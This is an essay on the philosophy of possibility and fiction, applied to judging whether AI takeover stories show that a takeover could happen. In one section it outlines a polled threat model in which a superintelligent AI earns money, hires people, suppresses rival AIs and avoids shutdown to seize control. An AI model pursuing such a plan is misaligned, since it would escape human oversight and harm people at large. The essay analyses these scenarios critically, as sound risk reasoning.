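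Eleven years later, *Transworld Depravity and Unobtainable Worlds* (Otte 2009) showed that the problem was worse. Under Plantinga's 1974 definition, it is *impossible* for everyone to be transworld depraved. Imagine a world where Adam makes only one free choice, and he rightly decides not to kill himself. God then announces that Adam has chosen well and makes him ruler of Eden. Plantinga's definition asks what Adam would have done if God had done everything God does in that world. That includes the announcement, which God could make only if Adam had chosen well. Adam therefore cannot go wrong under those conditions, so he cannot be transworld depraved.

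Otte repaired the definition by leaving out what God does after the choice, but found that this version also fails if God knows the future and announces Adam's choice in advance. Another version failed because Adam's suicide would have prevented his son Abel from existing, and so from doing wrong. Otte was satisfied with the version after that. According to the blogger exapologist (2009), Plantinga agreed with Otte's points.

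This history should worry anyone who relies on a story because it seems consistent. Plantinga was trying to prove consistency, and he defined his terms far more carefully than the author of a takeover story could. Leading philosophers, including the atheist William Rowe, accepted his argument, and Otte's short counterexample took 35 years to appear in print. But the failure of his argument did not show that God and evil are incompatible. Otte later gave an improved defence, and *A simpler free will defence* (2015) offers another that its authors consider more plausible.

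### Stories that may be true for all anyone knows

In *The Problem of Evil*, Peter van Inwagen (2005) uses "defence" for a story with a different aim. He imagines that a single mother, Clarissa, has left two very young children alone in her flat late at night, and that your Aunt Harriet declares her unfit to raise them. You reply that perhaps one of the children fell ill and Clarissa, who has no phone or car, went to the hospital for help. You want to show Aunt Harriet that, for all either of you knows, Clarissa had a good reason for leaving them.

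Van Inwagen thinks a defence needs more than consistency. It should describe a "real possibility", one that a neutral audience would see no reason to rule out. No lawyer would tell a jury that the real culprit might be the defendant's identical twin, of whom all record had been lost. That story is consistent with the evidence but too far-fetched to raise a real doubt. According to the Gifford Lectures website's summary of his 2003 lectures, van Inwagen thought that Plantinga's version, which uses transworld depravity, was true for all we know but not very plausible.

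The story of the lost twin is consistent but fails van Inwagen's standard, so consistency isn't enough to meet it. Consistency isn't required either, because what people can rule out depends on what they have noticed. In 1998 Howard-Snyder and O'Leary-Hawthorne thought that, for all we reasonably believe, everyone could be transworld depraved. Otte then showed that this was impossible on Plantinga's definition. An audience that sees no reason to rule out a takeover story might likewise have missed a contradiction in it.

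### What detail is good for

Detail can make contradictions in a claim easier to find, though it cannot make the claim consistent. The sentence "the AI became very rich" contains nothing to check. But suppose the AI starts with $1 million and doubles its money every month. After ten months it has just over $1 billion, and a reader can ask how it earned that much. After three years it would have about $69 quadrillion, far more than all the wealth in the world, so a story in which the doubling lasted that long would contradict elementary economics. The author could then write a version with slower growth. If a detailed story survives many such checks, we have some reason to think it is consistent, whereas a vague one may survive only because there was nothing to check.

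Detail can also tie the steps of a story to a background theory that people already trust. Let B be that theory and A the story's starting assumptions. If every later event *follows* from A and B, then the whole story is consistent with B as long as A is, because any contradiction derived from the later events could also be derived from A and B alone. This is a proof of relative consistency, like Hilbert's for geometry. In our example, the AI's $1 billion follows from its starting money and ten months of doubling, so adding it to the story can't introduce a new contradiction. A checker should instead examine the doubling, which is an assumption.

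Few events in a takeover story follow from earlier ones in this way. When someone agrees to sell the AI a factory, for instance, the author has added a new assumption. Such a step may merely fit the background theory, and steps that each fit it may not all fit together. For example, a company with 10,000 computer chips can use 6,000 to train a new model or 6,000 to serve its customers, but it can't do both at once. A checker therefore has to consider the new assumptions together as well as one by one.

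The result of a check also depends on how far we trust the background theory. Many philosophers believe that free will is compatible with determinism, which would mean that God could have created free people who were certain to do only good. If they are right, the free will defence is what van Inwagen calls "an impossible story". He replies that their account of free will is highly implausible, because it implies that the lower castes in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* are free. They always do what they want, but their rulers have conditioned them to want to obey. In his view, deducing a story's falsity from an implausible theory does not rule the story out as a real possibility. A critic who rejects a takeover story because it contradicts a forecast of slow economic growth is in a similar position, since the forecast may be no more certain than the story.

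## How can a story that reads smoothly contain a contradiction?

Suppose that a takeover story contains three claims about an AI's industrial expansion, several pages apart:

1. The AI builds 1,000 factories in a year.
2. Each factory occupies ten construction crews for six months.
3. Only 100 crews exist that year.

Any two of these claims can both be true. Claims 1 and 2 could be true if there were 5,000 crews, claims 1 and 3 if one crew could finish a factory in about five weeks, and claims 2 and 3 if the AI built fewer factories. But the three can't all be true. A hundred crews can work on ten factories at a time and complete two rounds in a year, so they can finish only 20.

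This calculation assumes that a crew works on one factory at a time, which the author probably never wrote down. The author might also drop claim 3 and let the factories produce robot crews. But the first ten factories don't open until the end of June, and the other 990 have to be under way by then to be ready by the end of December. That takes 9,900 crews, and the ten new factories would have to supply 9,800 of them on the day they opened, or 980 each. The repair introduces new numbers that someone also has to check.

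Nobody could find the original contradiction by comparing the claims two at a time. A story of 40 sentences contains 780 pairs, which a reader could check in 13 hours at one pair a minute. But a contradiction may appear only when three or ten sentences are taken together, and 40 sentences form about a trillion subsets. Checking them all at one subset a second would take about 35,000 years.

A contradiction can depend on every sentence in a 40-sentence story. For example, a list about 40 people could begin "the first is older than the second" and "the second is older than the third", and continue this way until it ends with "the fortieth is older than the first". All 40 sentences together imply that the first person is older than herself, but if we delete any one of them, the other 39 can all be true. In *Imagination and the Permissive View of Fictional Truth*, Kim discusses the Penrose stairs,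 a drawing that works the same way. Each flight looks like something a carpenter could build, but anyone who walks clockwise around the stairs goes down at every step and ends up back at the start.

If all 40 sentences can be true together, so can any subset of them, which means a checker doesn't have to test each subset. But the checker does have to show that the whole story can be true at once, and readers normally take in a story a little at a time.

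### Where contradictions hide

In the factory story, the contradiction is in numbers that nobody has multiplied. A contradiction can also depend on the meaning of a word. Tang (2019), in *Imaginability and Possibility*, points out that logic alone does not rule out a married bachelor, because we also need to know what "bachelor" means. Suppose a takeover story begins with an AI on an "isolated" computer, which the author defines as one that no signal can enter or leave. Two chapters later, the AI is reading the guards' email. Readers who took "isolated" to mean "well guarded" will not notice the contradiction.

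Readers also tend to overlook contradictions between passages that are far apart. In Act III of *Othello*, we're told that a sorceress gave Othello's mother the handkerchief, but in Act V we're told that Othello's father gave it to her. Xhignesse accepted each version while reading and noticed the contradiction only when thinking back. In *Harry Potter and the Goblet of Fire*, both 1 and 2 September 1994 are Mondays, but the two dates are many pages apart.

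Some of these clashes can be explained without a contradiction. Othello may have been lying. Arthur Conan Doyle gave Dr Watson a war wound in the shoulder in one Sherlock Holmes book and in the leg in another, but Nolan notes in *Impossible Fictions Part I* that Watson could have had two wounds.

A story can contradict a fact it never mentions. In the Harry Potter books, Merlin attended Hogwarts, a school that opened more than 500 years after his adventures with King Arthur. Readers who think of Merlin as vaguely medieval don't notice the problem, but fans who know the dates have tried to explain it by suggesting that he owned a time-travel device. A takeover story would have the same kind of flaw if an AI on Earth questioned a robot on Mars and got an answer within a minute, because a radio signal takes at least three minutes each way.

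The contradiction may also depend on a fact that nobody knows yet. In Louis Geoffroy's novel *Napoléon Apocryphe* (1841), which Nolan describes, Napoleon conquers the world and someone squares the circle. Geoffroy's first readers couldn't have shown that squaring the circle is impossible, because the proof came 41 years later.

Finally, an author can say that a character succeeded without showing how. In Ted Chiang's story "Division by Zero", the mathematician Renée Norwood proves that 1 = 2. Other mathematicians can't find a mistake in her proof, but readers never see the proof itself. Chiang could not have included it, because no such proof exists if arithmetic is consistent.

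In a takeover story, the author may write that the AI "found a way". Suppose it found a way to tell, for any computer program, whether the program would ever stop. Turing proved that no procedure can do this, but many readers would accept it as the sort of thing a superintelligence could do. If the AI instead found a way to win over a night guard, the story is probably consistent, although the author has used the same words. We can't tell the two cases apart until we ask what the AI did.

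### Gendler's tower and Priest's box

Philosophers have also put contradictions into stories on purpose. *The Puzzle of Imaginative Resistance* (Gendler, 2000) is mainly about why readers struggle to imagine morally deviant fictional worlds, such as one where killing a baby girl is right. Gendler thinks readers are mostly unwilling rather than unable to imagine such worlds. If so, even impossible things should be imaginable, and Gendler wrote a short story, "The Tower of Goldbach", to show that they are.

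In Tang's retelling, mathematicians discover that every even number is the sum of two primes. God is angry that they have learned one of nature's secrets and decrees that 12 will no longer be the sum of two primes. The mathematicians plead with him, and he agrees to change 12 back if they can find twelve among them who are still faithful. They find seven in one town and five in another. But 5 and 7 are the only two primes that add up to 12, so under God's decree the seven and the five don't make twelve. God takes pity on them and asks Solomon for help. Solomon rules that 12 both is and is not the sum of 5 and 7.

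The plot is easy to follow because, according to Gendler, we imagine impossible things "in ways that disguise their conceptual impossibility". When we pretend that a banana is a gun, we think about its shape and ignore what is inside it. Similarly, readers of the story can think about God's anger and the search for the faithful, and pay little attention to the arithmetic.

The contradiction in Priest (1997), *Sylvan's Box*, is obvious. Priest, the narrator, visits the farmhouse of his late friend, the logician Richard Sylvan, to help sort through his papers. He finds a small cardboard box labelled "Impossible Object". The box is completely empty, and it also has a carved wooden figurine fixed to its base. Priest checks this by touch. Sylvan's literary executor, Nick Griffin, looks inside and is just as stunned. They discuss the box late into the night, and over breakfast they start to worry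 about what companies and armies would do with it. At the end, Priest locks the box in his car and drives away with it, and Griffin buries it on the farm.

Priest follows the story with a comprehension test, asking whether the box was empty (yes and no), how many times Nick left the property (once), and whether the box was shot off to the moon (no). The last question matters because in standard logic every sentence follows from a contradiction. From "the box is empty", we can infer "the box is empty or it went to the moon". If we add "the box is not empty", it follows that the box went to the moon. Readers know that this does not happen in the story. Priest concludes that they must be using a *paraconsistent* logic, in which a contradiction does not entail everything.

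Lewis suggested making sense of an inconsistent story by splitting it into consistent parts. Priest replies that this would ruin the plot. In one part the two men would be amazed by an empty box, and in the other by a box with a figurine in it, but neither box is amazing.

### Do readers imagine the contradiction?

Tang thinks Gendler has confused imagining something with understanding it. We understand the sentence "this five-fingered leaf is oval" well enough to know it is wrong, but we can't imagine such a leaf. Tang also argues that we may seem able to imagine something at first, then find after careful thought that we can't. A reader can test this by picturing the seven faithful people standing beside the other five and counting along the line. In *Impossible Worlds*, a Philosophy Talk radio discussion, one host calls Gendler's story great but admits to being unable to imagine its world.

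Xhignesse agrees that readers do not imagine the contradiction, and suggests that they may instead picture something possible that is close to it. When reading Priest's story, Xhignesse pictures the box flickering between empty and full. A reader of Gendler's story might picture an astonished mathematician, or a god announcing the new arithmetic. Readers who make this substitution, which Xhignesse calls passing "the imaginative buck", may believe they have imagined the contradiction itself.

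Even if Xhignesse is right about this, contradictions could still be true in a story. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imaginative Resistance* treats what readers can imagine and what is true in a story as separate questions, and quotes Walton's remark that a reader may recognise that something is true in a story without imagining it. Xhignesse, however, denies that contradictions are ever true in fiction.

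Kim defends the opposite view. People accept more readily that the Penrose stairs are impossible stairs than that Sylvan's box is an impossible box. Kim thinks this is because we can see the stairs in a drawing but have to picture the box ourselves. Our inability to picture the box does not stop it from being both empty and full in the story. Kim adds that we wouldn't be arguing about the box if we didn't understand what was strange about it.

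Readers who dislike contradictions can often find a consistent interpretation. Nolan (2007), in *A Consistent Reading of "Sylvan's Box"*, suggests that the narrator sincerely *believes* he has found a contradictory box. This explains why he and Griffin are so shaken, and it doesn't require an impossible object. Nolan thinks there are impossible stories and is willing to say that Priest's interpretation is better, but he offers this one to people who disagree.

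Kim's *Choosing What's Fictionally True* discusses readers of "Division by Zero" who similarly accept only that Renée thinks she has proved that 1 = 2. Kim objects that this reading makes the story worse. Renée would be a less brilliant mathematician than Chiang presents, and her experience would no longer match that of her husband, who really does lose the empathy he had thought fundamental to himself. This is a good reason to choose one interpretation of a story over another, but it gives us no reason to think that anyone could prove that 1 = 2, which Kim agrees is impossible.

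### What the dispute means for takeover stories

A takeover story shows that an outline claim is consistent only if the story is consistent and the claim is true in it. Suppose that in the story with 1,000 factories and 100 crews, the AI wins because of what the factories produce. If Priest and Kim are right, the factories can get built and the AI can win in the story, but then the story is inconsistent. If Xhignesse is right, the 1,000 factories don't get built even in the story, and it's no longer clear that the AI wins. The story's author could follow Nolan and say that the survivors only believe the AI built so many factories. That would be consistent, but it would leave the AI's victory unexplained. So the story doesn't show that the claim is consistent, whichever philosopher is right about fiction.

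Tang's distinction between understanding and imagining is more useful here. A reader who follows every sentence of a takeover story has understood it, but may have pictured only frightened generals and screens going dark. Those scenes are easy to imagine even if the AI's plan is impossible, so being able to picture them is poor evidence that the plan is possible.

How much a contradiction matters depends on its role in the plot. Nolan separates accidental slips from contradictions that a story needs. Holmes would still have solved his cases if Conan Doyle had put Watson's wound in the shoulder in both books, but Priest would have had no story without the figurine in the box.

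We can test the factory story by changing "1,000" to "20" and asking whether the AI still wins. If it does, the larger number was a slip that the author can correct. If the AI needs a robot army that only 1,000 factories could produce, the author has to give the AI more crews or a different way to take power.

### Impagliazzo's five worlds

Gendler and Priest make their contradictions obvious, but others are harder to find. In *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (1995), the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo described five worlds. At least four of them are impossible, but nobody knows which ones.

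The worlds differ in how hard certain problems are for computers. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. A completed sudoku, for example, is easy to check, but a very large sudoku may be hard to solve. The P versus NP question is whether P and NP are the same class, meaning that every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly.

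Impagliazzo explained the worlds with a story. According to a well-known anecdote, a schoolteacher told his class to add the numbers from 1 to 100, and the young Carl Friedrich Gauss found the answer almost at once. Impagliazzo imagined that the teacher, Professor Grouse, wanted revenge and tried to set problems that Gauss could not solve. To embarrass Gauss properly, Grouse also had to be able to show the class a solution.

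| World | What is true there | What happens to Gauss |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something close to it. | Gauss solves any problem whose solution Grouse could show the class. |
| Heuristica | Hard problems exist, but they are hard to find. | Grouse needs about as long to find a hard problem as Gauss needs to solve it. |
| Pessiland | Hard problems are easy to find, but nobody can produce one together with its solution. | Grouse can defeat Gauss, but can't show the class a solution. |
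| Minicrypt | People can produce hard problems together with their solutions, but public-key cryptography is impossible. | Grouse defeats Gauss and shows the class the solution. |
| Cryptomania | Public-key cryptography is possible, so two people can agree on a secret while others listen. | Grouse and a favourite pupil openly agree on a problem that only the two of them can solve, although Gauss hears every word. |

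All five of Impagliazzo's descriptions make sense, and a novelist could set a book in any of these worlds. But the descriptions exclude one another, so at most one can be true. Which one is true is a question of mathematics, and mathematical facts are the same in every possible world. At least four of the worlds are therefore not just different from ours but impossible, as a world where 5 plus 7 is not 12 would be.

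P versus NP is one of the unsolved Millennium Prize problems. A proof that P = NP would show that we live in Algorithmica, though possibly in a version where the methods are too slow to use in practice. A proof that P ≠ NP would rule out Algorithmica but would not show which of the other worlds we live in. The usual axioms of mathematics may even be too weak to settle the question. In that case, adding the wrong answer to those axioms would not lead to a contradiction, but the answer would still be wrong.

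A takeover story can mix these worlds without anyone noticing. Suppose an AI in chapter 2 discovers a fast, practical method for solving every problem in NP, and uses it to read the world's encrypted messages. A rival AI steals the method. In chapter 9, the first AI uses public-key cryptography to hide its plans from the rival. Both chapters read well, but chapter 2 belongs in Algorithmica and chapter 9 in Cryptomania. The rival could use the stolen method to decrypt the first AI's plans.

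An editor who knew the subject could repair chapter 9 by having copies of the first AI share long random keys in advance and use each one only once. This encryption is secure in all five worlds. Chapter 2 is harder to assess. If P and NP are different, the AI's discovery is as impossible as squaring the circle, but today's readers can't prove that it is impossible, just as Geoffroy's readers in 1841 couldn't prove that the circle can't be squared.

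## How detailed must a story be before it supports a claim of possibility?

A reader who finds no contradictions in a takeover story may still wonder whether its events could happen. Philosophers have long argued about when imagining something gives us a reason to think it possible. They usually have in mind *metaphysical possibility*, the broadest kind, which allows even the laws of physics to differ from ours. David Hume wrote in 1739 that "nothing we imagine is absolutely impossible", and gave the example of a golden mountain. Wright (2018), in *Counter-Conceivability Again*, claims more cautiously that a lucid and detailed conception of how something might be the case is a good reason to think it possible, though we may later have to change our minds. This claim leaves open how much detail we need.

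### Yablo's criterion

Much of the later debate is about a test that the philosopher Stephen Yablo proposed in 1993. As Dohrn quotes it in *Modal Epistemology Made Concrete*, a claim p is conceivable for me if "I can imagine a world that I take to verify p". A world verifies p if p is true in it, and a world is complete, with nothing left open about its places, times or objects. Someone who can imagine such a world is justified in believing that p is possible, but may still be wrong.

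Yablo requires us to imagine a complete world because anything possible must be true in some complete world. Each of the three claims about the AI's factories and construction crews is easy to imagine on its own, but they are not all true in any complete world.

The test also excludes scenes that only seem to support a claim of possibility. Suppose we imagine scientists cheering around a computer because it has found an even number that refutes Goldbach's conjecture. Fischer and Leon point out in *The Modal-Knowno Problem* that this scene would look the same if the program had a bug. We can also imagine the scientists going home disappointed. To support the claim that the conjecture could be false, we would have to imagine the number itself, or at least something that makes its existence more likely.

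### Purple cows and transparent iron

Van Inwagen required only that a "defence" be true for all anyone knows, but he asks for much more from a claim of possibility. In his 1998 paper "Modal Epistemology", he argues that if Yablo is right, we know far less about what is possible than philosophers tend to assume. He accepts that a table could have been two feet to the left and that John F. Kennedy could have died of natural causes. He admits he can't explain how we know such things, and Vallicella, in *Notes on Van Inwagen on Modal Epistemology*, thinks this casts some doubt on whether we do. But van Inwagen denies that we know whether there could be a perfect being, or whether a person could exist without any matter. Well-known arguments about God and the soul depend on these possibilities.

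Most philosophers would readily agree that there could be a naturally purple cow, but van Inwagen argues that they haven't thought about what it would take. A purple pigment would have to be chemically possible. Genes would have to produce it and put it in the right places in the cow's coat, and those genes would have to fit into DNA that is still cow DNA. Someone who has considered none of this has pictured a purple animal shaped like a cow, but has not "in any useful sense" tried to imagine a world with naturally purple cows.

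Van Inwagen makes the same point about a thick sheet of transparent iron, in a passage that Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri quote in *Moderate Modal Skepticism*. We might imagine a physicist accepting a Nobel Prize, thanking everyone who supported the long search for transparent iron, and holding up something that looks like glass. Van Inwagen says that we have then imagined a world without settling whether it contains any transparent iron. According to *Precis of Van Inwagen's "Modal Epistemology"*, the scene would fit equally well with a practical joke or a conspiracy to fool the public. To imagine the iron itself, we would need the level of detail that physicists use to explain superconductivity.

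Such details can change our minds about what is possible. Fischer and Leon consider a solid bar of iron that floats in water. Iron is almost eight times as dense as water, so the bar would need different atoms, fewer atoms or much wider gaps between them. With different atoms it would no longer be iron, which is by definition the element with atomic number 26. Packing the atoms differently would change many of iron's other properties, and nothing suggests that iron's density could vary that much. Fischer and Leon admit that they may have overlooked something, but anyone who still thinks that iron could float now has to explain how.

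The Finnish article *Empiiriset elementit modaaliepistemologiassa* quotes one concession from van Inwagen, that perhaps we may let Planck's constant and other physical constants vary when we try to imagine transparent iron. This doesn't help a takeover story, because a warning about AI concerns a world with our physics.

He also compared the search for contradictions to reading a map that marks some uninhabitable islands, but not necessarily all of them. An island without a mark may still be uninhabitable. Likewise, finding no contradiction in a story does not show that its events are possible.

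### Do we have to imagine everything?

Geirsson, in *Conceivability and Defeasible Modal Justification* (2005), replies that van Inwagen's demand would also rule out the ordinary knowledge that van Inwagen accepts. To imagine a complete world where Kennedy died of natural causes, we would have to work out the later history of the United States, whether Jackie Kennedy would still have married Aristotle Onassis, and, if so, what the wedding would have been like. Nobody can work out these details, but we know that Kennedy could have died of natural causes.

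Geirsson proposes instead that justification comes in degrees. According to *Notes on Geirsson's "Conceivability and Defeasible Modal Justification"* (2021), even a sketchy scenario gives us some reason to think a claim is possible, and filling in the scenario can strengthen or remove that reason. For example, someone who imagines carnivorous rabbits may add detail and realise that the animals only look like rabbits. This person loses their reason for thinking carnivorous rabbits are possible, but does not learn that they are impossible.

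Geirsson also thinks training matters, because an expert in a subject can spot problems with an imagined scenario that others would miss, just as a trained musician hears mistakes in a symphony. This is plausible for chemistry and genetics, but nobody has had this kind of training with superintelligent AI.

Dohrn thinks Geirsson gives imagination too much weight as evidence of possibility. We can imagine receiving a medal for proving Goldbach's conjecture or for disproving it, but imagining either one doesn't give us even a weak reason to think that such a proof is possible. Dohrn is right about this example, so a takeover story needs more than the claim that the takeover succeeds to support a claim of possibility.

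Hawke (2011), in *Van Inwagen's modal skepticism*, defends van Inwagen and answers an objection like Geirsson's. In Dohrn's account of the proposal, an imagined scenario supports p only if its claims together entail p and each is less controversial than p. A claim can count as less controversial if it resembles something that has actually happened. Under this rule, we can ignore the Onassis wedding because we don't need it to derive Kennedy's death from natural causes. Hawke agrees with van Inwagen that some everyday claims pass the test and that far-fetched philosophical ones do not.

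Dohrn objects that claims may each be uncontroversial but impossible together, like the claims about factories and crews. This is a serious problem for Hawke, and for anyone who defends a takeover story one step at a time. Dohrn also objects that if we assess the claims together, they can't be less controversial than p, because p follows from them. This second objection fails because it would also imply that no proof of a surprising theorem could convince anyone, since the theorem follows from the axioms.

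### What we may leave open

Dohrn keeps Yablo's criterion but tries to make it less demanding. Yablo pointed out that we can imagine a tiger that has some definite number of stripes without deciding how many. We imagine the stripes *as determinate* without imagining them *determinately*. If we could treat any awkward detail this way, though, the test would be worthless. We could imagine a purple cow with some suitable DNA or other and leave van Inwagen's question unanswered.

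Dohrn's answer is that we may leave a detail open if the imagined world seems similar enough to the actual one, and that we judge this mostly by analogy with known cases. Four examples show how the analogies get weaker:

- *A table two feet to the left.* People move tables all the time, and the molecules inside have never got in the way, so we can ignore them.
- *Kennedy dying of natural causes.* Most people of his time died this way, and we can imagine that he did too.
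- *A record player with no background noise.* Engineers already know how to filter out unwanted sound. Someone still has to imagine how the filter and the record player would work together.
- *A naturally purple cow.* Mandrills, a kind of monkey, have bright red and blue skin, so evolution can give mammals such colours. Dohrn thinks this makes purple cows somewhat more credible but does not settle the matter.

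We can also argue that a strange case is possible by reaching it through a series of small changes. If Gandhi could have been born a month earlier, perhaps he could have been born two months earlier, and so on, although our confidence should fall with each step. Fischer and Leon warn against relying on such steps. An object that can weigh ten pounds may not be able to weigh eleven, because its frame might collapse. Similarly, an AI that could run one small company may not be able to run every company on Earth.

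Dohrn admits that we have no exact measure of similarity. The economist John Maynard Keynes asked whether a book bound in red morocco leather is more like one in blue morocco or one in red calfskin. People who disagree about whether an AI is more like a talented human or a new species will disagree about which precedents count.

### Possibility without worlds

Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri object to Yablo's test itself. They doubt that philosophers are entitled to assume complete possible worlds exist. Perhaps we can always describe a possible situation more specifically and never arrive at a complete one, just as every stretch of time may contain shorter stretches, with no instants. Even if everything possible is true in some world, it doesn't follow that we learn what is possible by imagining worlds. Philosophers define a possible world as a possible situation that leaves nothing open, so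 it seems more likely that we have to understand possibility before we can understand possible worlds.

Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri prefer a method that the philosopher Timothy Williamson proposed in 2007. We suppose that p is true and use our knowledge of the actual world to work out what else would be true. If a thorough search doesn't lead to a contradiction, we may conclude that p is possible. They think such a search can sometimes give us knowledge, even though we could always have missed a contradiction.

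This method requires detail, because it may take many steps to reach a contradiction, but it does not require a complete world. Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri add that the work generally gets harder the further p is from actuality. If we imagine drinking one more cup of coffee today, we can keep almost everything else we know about the world. A universe containing only two metal spheres orbiting each other is much stranger, but we can still use the laws of physics to predict how they would move. If the laws are different too, we hardly know where to start. Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri conclude that remote possibilities are difficult to know about, which is weaker than van Inwagen's claim that we can't know about them.

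This is a better guide than van Inwagen's distinction between everyday matters and everything else, because physics textbooks describe many possibilities that have nothing to do with everyday life. A takeover story meets this standard fairly well in some respects, since its author can keep the laws of physics, the map of the world and the way banks work. But our knowledge of the limits of planning and persuasion comes from humans, and we can't assume that a superintelligence would share them.

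### Chalmers's kinds of conceivability

Two distinctions from David Chalmers help to show what readers of a takeover story have achieved. A claim is *negatively* conceivable if we can't rule it out by reasoning alone, and *positively* conceivable if we can imagine a situation in which it is true. It is *prima facie* conceivable if it passes one of these tests when someone first considers it, and *ideally* conceivable if better reasoning would never overturn that result. Together, the distinctions give four kinds of conceivability, which the table applies to the claim that an AI takes over.

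| | Prima facie | Ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | A reader looks for a contradiction in the claim and finds none. | Nobody could ever find one, however well they reasoned. |
| Positive | A reader imagines events that seem to amount to a takeover. | Someone could fill in all the missing details without a contradiction, and the events would still amount to a takeover. |

In one of Chalmers's examples, each part of the story is easy to imagine, but the whole is impossible. You are alive just before noon, and nothing can kill you except an endless series of grim reapers. The first will kill you at 1 p.m. if you are still alive, the second at 12:30, the third at 12:15, and so on, each waiting half as long after noon as the one before. You can't live past noon, because at any later time some reaper would already have killed you. But no reaper can be the one that kills you, because infinitely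 many others would have had an earlier chance.

Chalmers thinks that prima facie positive conceivability is much better evidence of possibility than prima facie negative conceivability, and that positive conceivability that survives careful examination is better still. He thinks that something that survives such an examination very rarely fails in the end, though he suggests that Frege's set of all sets may be an example. Another may be Plantinga's claim that everyone could be transworld depraved, which philosophers accepted for decades under a faulty definition.

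He argues that *ideal* conceivability is a reliable guide to metaphysical possibility. Even if he is right, an ideally conceivable takeover might not be possible under our laws of physics. We can conceive of an object that travels at a billion metres per second, but physics rules it out. No human reader can confirm that a long story is ideally conceivable, either. An author can reasonably hope, at most, for a story that readers can positively imagine and that holds up when people with relevant knowledge examine it.

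### The placeholder problem

A geneticist might one day write out the DNA of a purple cow, but a human author can't write out a superintelligence's plan if no human could devise it. When a takeover story depends on such a plan, the author has to use a *placeholder*, a phrase used to report that a step succeeded without describing the step, such as "the AI found a weakness that nobody had noticed".

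A story with a placeholder at the decisive moment has the same gap as the Nobel ceremony. It may describe the confused generals and the silent newsrooms in detail, but these are signs that the plan worked, and the story leaves out the plan itself. We could just as easily imagine the AI looking for a weakness and finding none. The story also fails Hawke's test, because the claim that the AI found a way to defeat every government is about as controversial as the claim that it took over.

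The chess analogy makes placeholders seem more harmless than they are. Even Magnus Carlsen can't win when only the two kings are left on the board, because a king can't checkmate another king. Likewise, we can't know that a superintelligence would find a way to take over unless we have a reason to think that such a way exists.

We can sometimes have such a reason without knowing the plan. In the game of Chomp, two players take turns eating squares from a rectangular chocolate bar. A player chooses a square and eats it along with all the squares above it, to its right, or both. The bottom-left square is poisoned, and whoever eats it loses. On any bar with more than one square, the first player can force a win. Suppose the first player starts by eating only the top-right square. If this isn't a winning move, the second player has a winning reply. But the first player could have opened with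 that same move, which would have left the same position and won. So the first player must have a winning opening move, although the proof doesn't show which one it is.

An author can therefore leave the decisive step blank if an argument shows that there is some way to fill it in. Defenders of takeover stories have tried to give such an argument.

### Plans that humans can understand

The usual reply to the placeholder problem is to restrict the AI to steps that humans understand:

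1. A plan made up of such steps would succeed if a sufficiently capable agent carried it out.
2. A superintelligent AI would be at least that capable.
3. So the AI could take over, either with this plan or with a better one that we can't think of.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz tried this in 2023 with a series of Twitter polls. He asked people to assume that an AI smarter and much faster than humans was loose on the internet, could copy itself and wanted everyone dead. He ruled out the abilities sceptics find hardest to believe, so the AI could not improve its own intelligence or invent fundamentally new technology. Its plan also had to be simple. It would make money, pay people to do things, stop rival AIs from appearing and build up power without humans shutting it down. Eventually it would take control and automate the infrastructure it needed.

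Mowshowitz asked his readers whether each step would work if the earlier ones had. They were most divided over stopping rival AIs, which 43.7% thought would probably work and 48.6% thought would not. On the plan as a whole, 34.1% favoured the AI and 49.1% did not. These figures measure what his readers believed, not what is possible, but they help to locate the disagreement. Mowshowitz himself thought that stopping rivals was the key step and that he had more or less assumed it without argument. He wrote that if other superintelligent AIs exist, they can fight back.

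The exercise improves on a story about a secret weapon because readers can compare most of the steps with things people have done. Businesses make money and hire strangers, and small groups have seized control of countries. By Dohrn's standard, the author may omit many details of such steps. But this reasoning depends on several assumptions.

The story assumes that the plan would work. If the steps are within human reach, why hasn't a company or a government already carried them out? Mowshowitz answers that humans are slow, find it hard to coordinate and fear retaliation, whereas an AI could run thousands of copies of itself working together. This may be true, but then the plan depends on superhuman speed and coordination, even though each step is easy to understand. Humans have never done anything on that scale, so precedents for the separate steps don't show that the whole plan would work.

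It also assumes that a more capable agent can do everything a less capable one can. This is guaranteed in Chomp, because the first player can make any move that would have been available to the second. But an AI may lack options that a human seizing power would have. Soldiers may obey a general because they know him and believe he has the right to command them, and an AI doesn't gain that authority by being cleverer than he is. Ability can even reduce an agent's options. People may refuse to play cards with someone known for never losing, and they may refuse to deal with an AI if they know what it can do. A defender can answer that the AI could hide its abilities or work through people whom others trust, but the story then has to include those steps.

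The reasoning also fails when the opponents are just as capable. If one superintelligent AI can use a plan, a rival with similar resources can use it too, and they can't both end up in sole control. An author who wants a particular AI to win has to give it a head start or some other advantage.

Even if all the assumptions hold, the reasoning does not cover methods that humans could not understand. Finding a flaw in the simple plan shows only that this plan fails. Mowshowitz worried that his restrictions might mislead people into thinking that a superintelligence would have nothing better to try.

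### Which details may a story omit?

Fischer and Leon argue that imagining something is poor evidence that it is possible when we have reason to think that some unexamined details matter and no reason to think that anyone could work them out successfully. We can base a workable standard for takeover stories on this argument. An author may omit a detail if the outcome doesn't depend on it, or if a known case or a general argument gives us reason to think someone could fill it in.

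| What the author leaves out | Does the outcome depend on it? | Is there a reason to think someone could fill it in? | May the author omit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The names of the AI's programmers | No | Not needed | Yes |
| How the AI rents computers | Yes | Yes, businesses do this every day. | Yes |
| How the AI persuades one employee to break a rule | Yes | Yes, people have often done this. | Yes |
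| How the AI stops every possible rival | Yes | No, nobody has done anything similar. | No |

A precedent has to match the scale of the step as well as its type. Suppose the AI needs 1,000 employees to break a rule and keep quiet about it. If each has an independent 99% chance of keeping quiet, the chance that they all do is about 1 in 23,000. This could still happen, but examples of one disloyal employee are weak evidence for it. The author should explain how the AI keeps the secret, or change the plot so that it needs fewer people.

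The author should also ask the second question about all the omitted details together, because the AI may have enough resources for each one but not for all of them.

If the author can't fill an important gap, the honest course is to state the missing step as an assumption, as in "If there is a way to stop every rival, an AI could take over." The story then gives readers a reason to think a takeover is possible only to the extent that they have some other reason to believe the assumption.

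## Which objections can a consistent story answer?

Suppose a detective thinks the cook stole the silver from a London house at midnight. Someone objects that the cook was having dinner in Paris at six. The detective replies that the cook could have caught the eight o'clock train. This answers the objection by describing a way both claims could be true. But it doesn't show that the cook was on the train, or that everyone in London that night was a thief.

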